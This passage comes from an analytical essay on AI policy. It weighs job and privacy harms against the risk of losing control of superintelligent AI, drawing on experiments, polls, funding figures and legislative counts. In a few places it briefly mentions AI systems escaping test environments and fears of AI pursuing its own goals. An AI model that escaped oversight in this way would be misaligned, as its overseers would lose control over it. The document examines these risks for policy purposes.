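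Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both arguments for describing societies that move towards disaster without resisting. Jedlička says both include only feedbacks that make things worse, and none that lead people to change course. Real societies argue about new technologies, organise against them and sometimes reject them. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people can choose whether to walk through.

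This argument works well against Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, in which people put up with mass unemployment and constant surveillance for years and fail to elect anyone who fixes either. It is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh's general hypothesis, which allows for partial recoveries.

The argument that societies have adapted to machines before works less well against Kulveit and colleagues, who worry that AI will remove the means of adapting. Nineteenth-century workers won shorter hours partly because factories stood idle without them. If AI takes away that leverage, the conditions that made past adaptation possible no longer hold. The researchers also expect some remedies to shift the problem elsewhere. If a government supports everyone with payments from AI profits, people can eat, but they depend entirely on a government that no longer needs them.

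Jedlička concludes that the mere expectation of superhuman AI could cause severe social conflict before the AI exists, because people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour of bankruptcy, for example, can start a run on a healthy bank. Resistance makes a smooth loss of human power less likely, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

The reply does show that timing matters. Workers are in a much stronger position to demand a share in the ownership of AI companies, or legal limits on monitoring, while employers still need their work.

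### The view that loss of control makes the rest secondary

Some people who work on AI safety accept that job losses and surveillance are real problems but put them second. Their reason, according to the introductory page on AI risk, is that a superintelligence that can outcompete people for jobs "might also be able to kill us all". The page adds that if humanity survives, AI might produce so much that nobody needs to work to live.

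Human extinction from a loss of control would be worse than job or privacy problems, since it would leave no wages to protect. But those problems still matter if that disaster doesn't happen. If the chance of a strict loss of control is 10%, there is a 90% chance that people will have to live with whatever happened to jobs and privacy. Even if the chance is 50%, a sensible plan would cover both outcomes.

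An economy can produce plenty for everyone without giving it to everyone, and the owners of the machines would have fewer practical reasons to share it than employers have now. Kulveit and colleagues argue for this reason that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is useful but not enough. For example, an AI that perfectly obeys a company will help it replace its staff.

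If Kulveit and colleagues are right, job losses could become a safety problem as AI improves. Losing a few thousand trainee jobs is a labour-market problem, but a permanent loss of influence by nearly everyone would be an existential catastrophe by the usual definition, even if no machine had ever disobeyed an order. They want governments to track warning signs that include labour's share of national income and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes. In the office with forty posts, the labour economists would do this tracking.

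## Whether concern about superintelligence takes attention from jobs and privacy

People who make the distraction argument say that talk of future catastrophe uses up attention and money that would otherwise go to harms AI causes now, such as lost jobs and invasions of privacy. They assume that the supply of attention and money is largely fixed. But legislatures can add hearings, donors can give more, and newspaper readers can worry about two things at once. Whether the argument is right depends on how people and institutions behave, and both sides made claims about this for some time before anyone studied it.

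### The argument at its strongest

The best-known version of this argument is a *Nature* editorial from June 2023. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that doomsday talk makes AI look all-powerful, which spurs countries to compete for it, and that this competition brings in investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It added that such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a policy-research organisation in New York, said that letters from industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". Kak's colleague Sarah Myers West objected that discussing how to control systems that don't exist yet "puts intervention way off on the horizon", when biased systems and leaks of private information need action now.

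AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates the effects of automated systems, has published a more developed version of this argument. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that long-term risks are serious, and that work on present harms and work on future harms could in theory help each other. They think this stops being possible when those focused on long-term risks multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people, because no present harm can compare with the result. They also object that the calculation has no place for rights such as privacy, which greater benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh.

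They also explain why companies might welcome concern about superintelligence. Profits continue as long as AI stays controllable, and would no longer matter to anyone if it didn't. Warning about extinction therefore costs a company nothing in the near term, while a rule about personal data could cost it money this year.

Both points are valid in some cases. The first applies to people whose argument depends on future generations, but Jones's model supported large spending on safety even with no weight on those generations. The second doesn't apply to proposals like the Sanders–Casar bill, which would pause advanced AI development and directly reduce the companies' revenue.

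The critics are making four separate claims, which need different kinds of evidence:

- People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms.
- Legislators spend time on future AI that they would otherwise spend on jobs and privacy.
- Safety research gets money that would otherwise pay for work on present harms.
- Officials listen to technologists and executives, and leave out people who study present harms or suffer from them.

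Any one of these could be true while the others are false. A donor can move money without a single voter changing their mind.

### The premises, and the replies to them

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument that concern about existential risk is a distraction in two steps, and they doubt both. The first step is that talk about existential risk has four effects on investment, executives, companies and politicians. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. One of the seven researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter and campaigns on AI risk, so their replies deserve the same scrutiny as the argument.

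**Hype and investment.** Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear of AI. They add that more investment could also support work on current problems.

Executives are prominent in the debate over superintelligence, and critics say they dominate it and ask to regulate themselves. Executives were also prominent in debates over tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. Swoboda and colleagues attribute their influence to wealth and existing power. They also point out that many academics and people from civil society signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI.

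The researchers find little evidence that AI companies steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. Whistleblowers at OpenAI alleged that the company's staff agreements stopped them from reporting safety risks to regulators, which would be inconsistent with wanting people to talk about the dangers of AI.

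California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current AI problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that these effects need not cause distraction, because attention isn't always zero-sum. They concede that there are some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data may do nothing about existential risk, so a laboratory that spends time on it has less time for work that would reduce that risk.

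These replies show that the critics haven't proved their case, but not that distraction never happens. The explanation based on ChatGPT is plausible but untested, and a handful of incidents can't establish how companies usually behave. Executives could also use talk of extinction to argue for self-regulation even if their influence came from elsewhere.

### What headlines do to people's worries

The claim about individuals is the easiest to test. Hoes and Gilardi tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recorded their hypotheses in advance (preregistration), so they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

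Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that what each group read would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

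Participants then rated several possible outcomes. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI could cause each one, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. These are the main estimates for people who read about existential risk:

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
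| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as significant. The adjustment is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four results would be expected to fall below 0.05 by luck.

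The headlines shifted people's views of existential risk as expected, at least on the five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in Study 1 they slightly increased it.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, as the distraction argument predicts. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity might think that losing a job matters less. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 narrowly misses the usual threshold, but that alone is not enough reason to dismiss the result. A better reason for doubt is that Study 3 found a rise of 0.11 points instead. The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a fall as large as 0.42 is hard to reconcile with Study 3.

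Study 3 wasn't an exact repeat, though, because it had no British participants and people rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. The fall in Study 2 was probably due to chance, but a third test in Britain would be useful.

The experiments also can't show how institutions divide their attention. Reading five headlines in one sitting is a poor substitute for years of news coverage. Participants can rate both job losses and extinction nine out of ten, but a committee with one free afternoon has to choose between them. If every voter worried equally about both but the committee's chair had met only safety researchers, a survey experiment would find no distraction even though the committee's agenda would favor safety.

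### What happened to policy and funding in 2023

Swoboda and colleagues take much of their evidence about institutions from Grunewald, who examined what happened after the risk of extinction from AI became front-page news in spring 2023. Grunewald worked in AI governance and acknowledged being closer to the people worried about existential risk. The analysis covered policy, internet searches, grants, the social-media followings of AI ethics advocates, and a comparison with environmentalism. Grunewald considered each kind of evidence weak on its own.

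The most important policy measure was President Joe Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023. It covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement, which suggests that talk of extinction had not crowded out present harms. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had complained that hypothetical harms diverted resources and legislative attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on workers' rights, privacy-enhancing technology and deepfakes.

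The order didn't last. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the Trump administration began dismantling Biden's AI policies after the 2024 election because it saw them as barriers to innovation. The order's provisions on privacy and jobs were therefore lost because of enthusiasm for AI rather than fear of superintelligence.

The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 fits the distraction argument better. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. Grunewald accepted this as some evidence of crowding out, but gave it less weight than the executive order because an international summit naturally concentrates on global dangers. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better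 placed to deal with bias and mass automation, which is a good answer only if those bodies do deal with them.

Grunewald also compared Google searches for different subjects. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by about 0.3 and interest in copyright fell by about 0.3. The effect on most other subjects was indistinguishable from zero. These figures depend on a simple causal model in which no hidden factor affects both kinds of search, and Grunewald said the model was inaccurate. Despite the negative estimate, searches about copyright rose overall during the year.

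Organisations working on present harms didn't seem to have more trouble raising money. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023, raising the annual amount from about $114,000 to $443,000. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms. But foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so figures from late 2023 could rule out only a sudden collapse in funding.

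The comparison with environmentalism was inconclusive. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and one could argue that climate change has taken attention from it. Exposure has fallen in richer countries, but as Grunewald noted, this doesn't rule out a distraction, because exposure might otherwise have fallen faster.

### Later evidence on legislators and news coverage

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) analysed 684 federal documents from January 2020 to 20 January 2026, including bills that never passed. It recorded which risks each document mentioned and whether the document described detailed measures against them.

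| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

Privacy comes up almost five times as often as AI with misaligned goals, so concern about superintelligence has hardly displaced it from the federal agenda. The case is less clear for jobs, which get about as much attention as misaligned goals but much less than dangerous capabilities, a category that includes weapons development and hacking as well as AI that copies itself. That gap gives some support to the view that safety has crowded out labour policy.

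The counts have serious limits. A narrow bill counts as much as a major executive order, and the archive leaves out general privacy and employment laws that don't mention AI. An AI model classified the documents, and MIT, which runs the mapping project behind the data, warns that the model tends to mark a document as covering a risk when it only uses the language of governance. Above all, the totals don't show what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned superintelligence.

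Even a falling share of attention wouldn't prove that concern about superintelligence takes attention from jobs and privacy, because total attention can grow. Suppose a committee holds ten days of hearings on AI, all about jobs and privacy. Public alarm then leads it to hold sixteen days, five of them about control. The share for jobs and privacy falls from 100% to 69%, but they get eleven days instead of ten.

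Migineishvili and colleagues read the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. Privacy risks appeared in 44% of the reports, as did inequality and worse jobs. None mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, although 48% of the research papers used for comparison did. Time spent on that risk therefore did not limit the committees' work on jobs.

Members of Congress had also said little about the subject. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a review of every member's public statements, found only about 20 who took human-level AI seriously, and several of those worried only about losing a race with China. Both parties were preoccupied with that race, which may have taken more attention from jobs and privacy than concern about extinction did. AI models did the research and scoring for the review, so its totals are rough.

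All this evidence may already be out of date. LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that by September 2026, lawmakers in both parties were floating proposals amid concern that developers could lose control of frontier models. The federal count stops eight months earlier. A weak effect is easy to miss when few legislators care about control, so the next Congress will be a much better test of the distraction argument than the Congress Grunewald studied.

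News coverage shows a similar pattern up to 2025. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms (2025)* found existential risks in 7.24% of the articles in its international sample, compared with 13.6% for privacy and 13.0% for discrimination. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media (2025)* compares coverage between countries and finds significant differences for every broad category of risk except privacy and security. If stories about rogue AI regularly displaced stories about privacy, one might expect privacy coverage to vary between countries too. This result is only a hint that they don't, because the study could have missed a small difference.

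### Who gets the money

Open Philanthropy is a large funder with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do the most good. Loi and colleagues report that it has directed $336 million to AI safety research. El Louadi complains that concern about superintelligence diverts funding from observable harms.

Funding to address present harms has also grown. Ten foundations pledged $500 million in October 2025 to a joint programme called Humanity AI, according to Cummings's *Humanity AI's First $18M* (2026). Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) describes the programme's first pooled grants, $8 million for named organisations and $10 million for an open call. TechEquity received $500,000 to hold technology companies accountable for their effects on prosperity, according to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI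 Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

The two totals don't show that present harms now get more money than safety, because pledges aren't grants, the totals cover different periods, and neither is complete. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a list of safety funders, relies on public grants for one major source because the total of that source's private grants was unknown to its compiler.

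Safety research takes money from work on jobs only if the same donor would otherwise have paid for that work, so comparing total spending wouldn't answer the question. A foundation whose mission is to prevent extinction might have spent the money on pandemics instead. Competition for people could be more direct, since a computer scientist who works on alignment could have worked on privacy. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

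### Whose expertise counts

The Nature editorial also called for the British summit to include researchers who study AI's harms and representatives of communities at particular risk. Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) quotes this demand in a blog post criticising the editorial for dismissing fears about human-level AI without engaging with them. The request is reasonable, though the blogger found it tiresome. Somebody who has investigated a faulty benefits system knows things about how public bodies use software that a machine-learning researcher may not.

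The definition of "AI safety" can affect which experts take part in policy discussions. *What Is AI Safety? (2025)* compares two scenarios. In one, the term covers any harm from AI, and officials consult whoever knows how to prevent it. In the other, the term covers only catastrophes from future systems, so experts on present harms are excluded from political deliberation about safety. Companies could then advertise their commitment to safety while resisting effective regulation.

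Something like this happened on a small scale when the 2026 International AI Safety Report dropped privacy and bias. The reasons were respectable, but privacy specialists now have a smaller role in a review that governments set up. This claim has the clearest supporting examples of the four.

Loi and colleagues offer a more specific case. Open Philanthropy ran a fellowship that placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich was later one of four senators who led the Senate's year-long series of forums on AI policy. The placement shows how a funder can gain access, and critics are right to track that access. To show that it took attention from jobs and privacy, they would also need to find a subject that Heinrich dropped or a witness the senators didn't hear.

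### The opposite complaint

Some people who fear loss of control think that immediate concerns take attention from superintelligence, rather than the reverse. *Why They Disagree (2025)*, which breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, counts six speakers who said that complacency and denial delay safety work. One reason they gave was that people respond only to immediate crises. Only one speaker argued that speculation obscures present harms. These counts depend on who was speaking, so they don't show which complaint is right.

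Governor Newsom vetoed a bill about the largest AI models, arguing that it overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised ones. Swoboda and colleagues cite the veto as evidence that politicians still attend to present harms, but it could equally be evidence that concern about other risks helped to defeat a safety measure. Newsom also worried about the burden on California's AI companies, and that may have mattered more.

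Some safety advocates also complain that arguments over biased AI have made "safety" a toxic word among Republicans, who then won't listen to warnings about catastrophe. That may be true of particular offices, but the claim is anecdotal, like most of those on the other side in 2023. Hoes and Gilardi tested only whether warnings about catastrophe distract from AI's immediate harms.

The *Nature* editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" drew a similar objection. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) accused the journal of failing to consider the consequences of being wrong. Price later developed this point into the argument about the burden of proof in *Big bang, low bar*.

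### Whether the two concerns reinforce each other

A more optimistic view is that worry about one kind of harm makes people take the other more seriously. Swoboda and colleagues argue that a wider range of dangers strengthens the case for overseeing AI companies now. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in Time magazine, that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

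The experiments offer only faint support, because the small rise in concern about immediate harms in Study 1 didn't hold up in Study 3.

Narayanan's testimony is better evidence because it comes from someone who is sceptical about superintelligence and once accepted the distraction argument. After Hoes and Gilardi published their results in 2025, Narayanan publicly admitted having been wrong, and said the change of mind had come more than a year earlier. Narayanan distinguished distraction in individual opinion from distraction among the groups that lobby governments, and thought neither had happened. In Narayanan's view, the AI safety and AI ethics camps had often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's executive order, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

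Loi and colleagues would reply that this can't last while one camp's method always ranks extinction first. But they also argue, much as Kasirzadeh does, that present harms could lead to a future catastrophe. In their account, this would happen through the erosion of democracy and of countries' ability to cooperate. A safety researcher who found that convincing would have a reason to care about privacy law without giving up the method that ranks extinction first.

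How much the two camps help each other probably depends on what a government is deciding. If it has no AI office, both camps want one, and a minister who hears from both is more likely to set it up. Once the office has forty posts and no prospect of more, the camps compete for those posts. Calling work on control a distraction then assumes that it deserved fewer posts, and as Grunewald argued in 2023, that depends on how large the risks are.

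## What the public and policy specialists put first

Legislators who divide the forty posts answer to voters and take advice from specialists, so they need to know what both groups think. Pollsters can ask whether people worry about a problem or how they rank it against others, or try to find out whether it would move them to act. The answers often differ. A homeowner may worry about fire, rank it well below the cost of food, and not have tested the smoke alarm in years. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on distraction measured only worry.

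### Worry when a pollster asks

Americans worry about control of AI and jobs about equally when they can name as many worries as they like. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC), in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the US government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, but only about half said so of promoting innovation.

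Most people also expect harm to jobs and privacy. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June, 71% thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In a February survey of 5,119 adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 71% expected the growing use of AI to make their personal information less secure, and 3% expected it to become more secure. These are predictions, though, and a retired person can expect fewer jobs without worrying about it.

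Voters are slightly more likely to say AI hurts privacy than to say it hurts jobs. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) describes an April Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, in which 63% said AI hurts people's privacy and 56% said it hurts job creation. The pollsters didn't ask how much AI hurts either one.

Answers about human extinction vary far more because pollsters have asked about it in different ways. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presents a poll by the magazine The Argument. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) covers a poll that the research firm Public First ran for Politico. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the highest figure. The pollsters surveyed 1,202 adults, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned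 About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity* (2026).

| Poll | People surveyed in 2026 | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, in Jain | 3,008 registered voters, 29 May–3 June | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico, in The Blaze | 2,064 adults, 13–15 September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or there is a significant risk of it | 37% |
| Politico, in The Blaze | The same adults | Either of those answers, or a moderate risk | 63% |
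| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 adults, 24–27 September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could sensibly be "concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival without thinking extinction likely. Quinnipiac's 73% therefore doesn't mean three-quarters of Americans expect a catastrophe. Part of the gap between June and September may be a real change of opinion, since several current and former Anthropic employees had just made headlines by warning that AI could kill everyone. Pollsters would have to ask the June question again to find out.

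Quinnipiac also asked which of two dangers concerned people more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use it to harm others.

Human misuse covers a terrorist who designs a pathogen as well as a boss who spies on staff, so this doesn't show that people put jobs and privacy ahead of safety. But a safety team that studied only rogue AI would miss human misuse, which more people fear.

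The CBS poll also found that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about other aspects of AI. So the public doesn't seem to divide into a jobs camp and a control camp the way many researchers do.

### AI compared with other issues

When voters consider AI alongside other issues, it ranks below most of them. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (October 2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, which put it eleventh out of sixteen issues, just behind gun policy. The economy came first with 84%. AI was very important to 54% of voters backing Democratic candidates and 34% of those backing Republicans.

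Pew let respondents call every issue very important, whereas The Argument asked voters for their top two issues. Only 6% named AI. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity but left it out of their top two, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction was likely.

AP-NORC's polls show a similar drop. In one, 8 in 10 adults called human control of AI very important. Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (2026) reports that in another poll the same month, about 4 in 10 registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for the next Congress, compared with about 8 in 10 for lowering the cost of living.

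Jain's title says that voters who expect extinction "don't care", but another explanation is that they don't think politicians can help. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and people with that view could reasonably vote on something the government might fix.

Worries about AI and jobs can also show up in election polls under a different heading. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told AP-NORC's reporters that his main concern about AI was job losses, including his own. On Pew's list of issues, he might well choose "the economy", but someone afraid of losing control of AI has no other obvious option. These polls therefore can't show whether jobs or control matters more to voters.

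Poll results also depend on which issues are listed. NDTV's *US Midterms* (2026) mentions a September Emerson poll in which AI regulation was among the most important factors in people's voting decisions, alongside the Iran war, jobs, tariffs, petrol prices and immigration.

Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), an article by a pollster, reports that voters leaned towards the economy when asked whether they worried more about AI disrupting it or about AI falling out of human control. The article gives no percentages, and it dates from July, before the alarm of the autumn. It is still the closest result to a direct comparison of jobs and control, and it counts against the argument for shifting priorities if popularity is the test.

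### What would move people to act

The best evidence on what moves people to act comes from a test of campaign messages. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to learn which messages would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 people each answered 15 questions online. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling.

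The theme of jobs did best, followed by children. Existential risk did worst overall, and was worst or second-worst for most groups. It did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, coming fourth.

This contrasts with the same researchers' evidence on worry. They cite polls in which about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. In the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey of five countries, 57% were concerned about jobs. If worry were enough to move people, the two themes should have done about equally well.

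Respondents had to choose the best and worst of four messages each time, so one theme had to finish last even if all six would have moved people. Each theme also had only three messages, so one weak message could lower its score a lot. A message about an AI therapist did this to the mental health theme. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst.

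Nobody in the test actually signed anything. People in focus groups cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore be better at getting people's attention than at getting them to take political action.

Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public, and they work for organisations that campaign on or study such issues. They take existential risk from AI seriously, but they propose campaigning on everyday worries because this could create demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. They don't treat a message's unpopularity as evidence that the danger is small.

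They offer three reasons why warnings of extinction have little effect: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond most to things that affect their own lives. The message test didn't measure any of these. The last reason suggests that the result may have changed, because in October 2025 most people knew of AI systems breaking out of their test environments only from films, and by the autumn of 2026 Anthropic's incidents had put such a breakout in the news.

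Some polls in 2026 came closer to measuring how people would vote. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), from late September, reports in its headline that 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Respondents could say this without giving anything up, and "guardrails" could mean rules on almost anything.

In Pew's October report, 61% of voters disliked it when leaders support building data centres near them, including 43% who disliked it a lot. Only 8% liked it. A data centre is built on a specific site, so people who are uneasy about AI can oppose it at a planning meeting. They have no similar way to oppose misaligned goals or an employer's decision not to advertise a job.

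### How the choice of specialists affects the answer

The results of a survey of specialists depend heavily on who is invited. In a Delphi study, researchers question a panel of experts in repeated rounds, usually showing them a summary of everyone's anonymous answers so that they can reconsider. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports on a version designed to bring out disagreements over policy. The researchers invited 203 European experts in 2024, and 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds. Most came from universities, think tanks, campaign groups and EU institutions, and very few from industry.

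When the researchers asked about risks to democratic societies, concentration of power came first with 55%, followed by disinformation (46%), algorithmic discrimination (41%) and economic disruption (32%). Several experts said near- and medium-term risks concerned them more than long-term existential ones. Only about 22 people answered, so the gap between disinformation and discrimination is one person. The wording also made some answers more likely, since "democratic societies" brings propaganda to mind more readily than a laboratory accident.

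When the panel ranked what AI governance should do, it put making AI transparent, fair and trustworthy first and evaluating the safety of advanced models second. At least some of the experts who doubted that AI poses an existential risk apparently still wanted advanced models to be tested.

African governments put economic development first. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 speeches, press releases and statements by ten governments and the African Union, along with the Union's AI strategy and those of 13 countries. All the strategies heavily emphasised economic development. Iluobe and Selvan rated attention to safety as low in six of the 13 national strategies and high in only two, Nigeria's and Morocco's. Where governments did discuss safety, they mostly meant disinformation, data privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs, and they wrote little about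 increasingly capable frontier models.

The obvious explanation is poverty, since a government that can't supply reliable electricity has more urgent problems than superintelligence. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI". Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this explanation but point out that disinformation and job losses are already affecting African countries, and that large technology companies influence governments' priorities.

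African countries also have a reason to put privacy first because they mostly use frontier models built by companies elsewhere. A ministry in Lusaka acting alone can do little to reduce the chance of catastrophe, because it has no laboratories to inspect, but it can act on data protection in Zambia. A sensible official there could rank loss of control as the worst danger and still spend the budget on privacy.

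Iluobe and Selvan studied what governments say on occasions devoted to AI, not what they spend. The researchers based their ratings on their own reading of the documents, and they argue openly that governments should pay more attention to safety.

American security officials have very different views. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most of those surveyed expected AGI-like systems within a few years. A sizeable minority feared that AI would escape human control, with potentially very harmful consequences. The survey closed before the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, according to the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, so those incidents don't explain the concern. Security officials may take such scenarios more seriously than people who study discrimination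 law because their job is to prepare for hostile powers.

The mix of professions on a panel can change which issue it puts first. Suppose 80% of security specialists would put control first, but only 20% of labour specialists would. A panel of 15 security and 5 labour specialists would then favour control by 13 to 7. With 5 security and 15 labour specialists, control would lose by the same margin, even though opinion within each profession is unchanged. A larger panel with the same proportions would split the same way. An organiser could publish the results for each profession separately, so that legislators could at least see where the majority came from.

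### What popularity can tell a government

Polls are poor evidence of how likely humans are to lose control of AI. Most respondents have never tested a frontier model, and even experts disagree widely. Public concern could also double after a frightening film without any change in the danger.

Opinion matters more in judging how bad an outcome would be. An economist can't work out from wage data how much a warehouse worker minds a camera over the packing table without asking the worker. A country's people also have to be asked how much economic growth they would give up to keep their privacy or to lower a risk to everyone's life.

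Jobs fall somewhere in between. A translator may notice months before a statistician that commissions are falling, but can't easily tell whether AI or a weak economy is responsible. Pew's 71% is therefore weak evidence about the labour market in 2046, though it does show that people would like a government to have a plan.

Public support also makes a policy easier to pass and harder to repeal. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Slower development was the only drawback mentioned in the question, so support might shrink in a real campaign, where opponents could raise others, such as higher prices or a lead for China. But a government that wants to inspect frontier models doesn't need to wait for voters to make AI their top priority.

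If voters prioritize a danger only after they have seen it do damage, a government that follows the polls will start too late on safeguards that take longer to put in place. People who can't vote, including children and people in other countries, would have to live with the same AI but have no say in when that work starts.

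## Whether the same measures can serve both sets of concerns

Legislators who answer to both voters and specialists might hope to pass measures that help with jobs, privacy and control at once. In October 2016, the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across US federal agencies, came close to saying that they need not choose between these concerns. It wrote in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that near- to medium-term federal policy should be "almost exactly the same" whether or not people were right to fear superintelligence, and concluded that these fears should have little influence on current policy.

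### What the White House assumed in 2016

The conclusion depended mainly on how far away human-level AI was. The council accepted what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that it was at least decades away, and the officials who signed the covering letter thought it very unlikely within 20 years. If a safeguard takes 5 years to build and nobody will need it for 20, a government loses little by spending the first 15 on other problems.

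That premise has not lasted. The council cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040, according to *White House submissions and report on AI safety* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with superintelligence. Erdil, who expects a longer wait than many current forecasters, also gives 2040 as a median date, though for full automation. So a sceptic now gives about the same date as a typical researcher did then, but that date is 14 years away instead of 24. The council also saw a "broad chasm" between general AI and AI built for one task, such as translation, but a single frontier model can now translate, write software and prove theorems.

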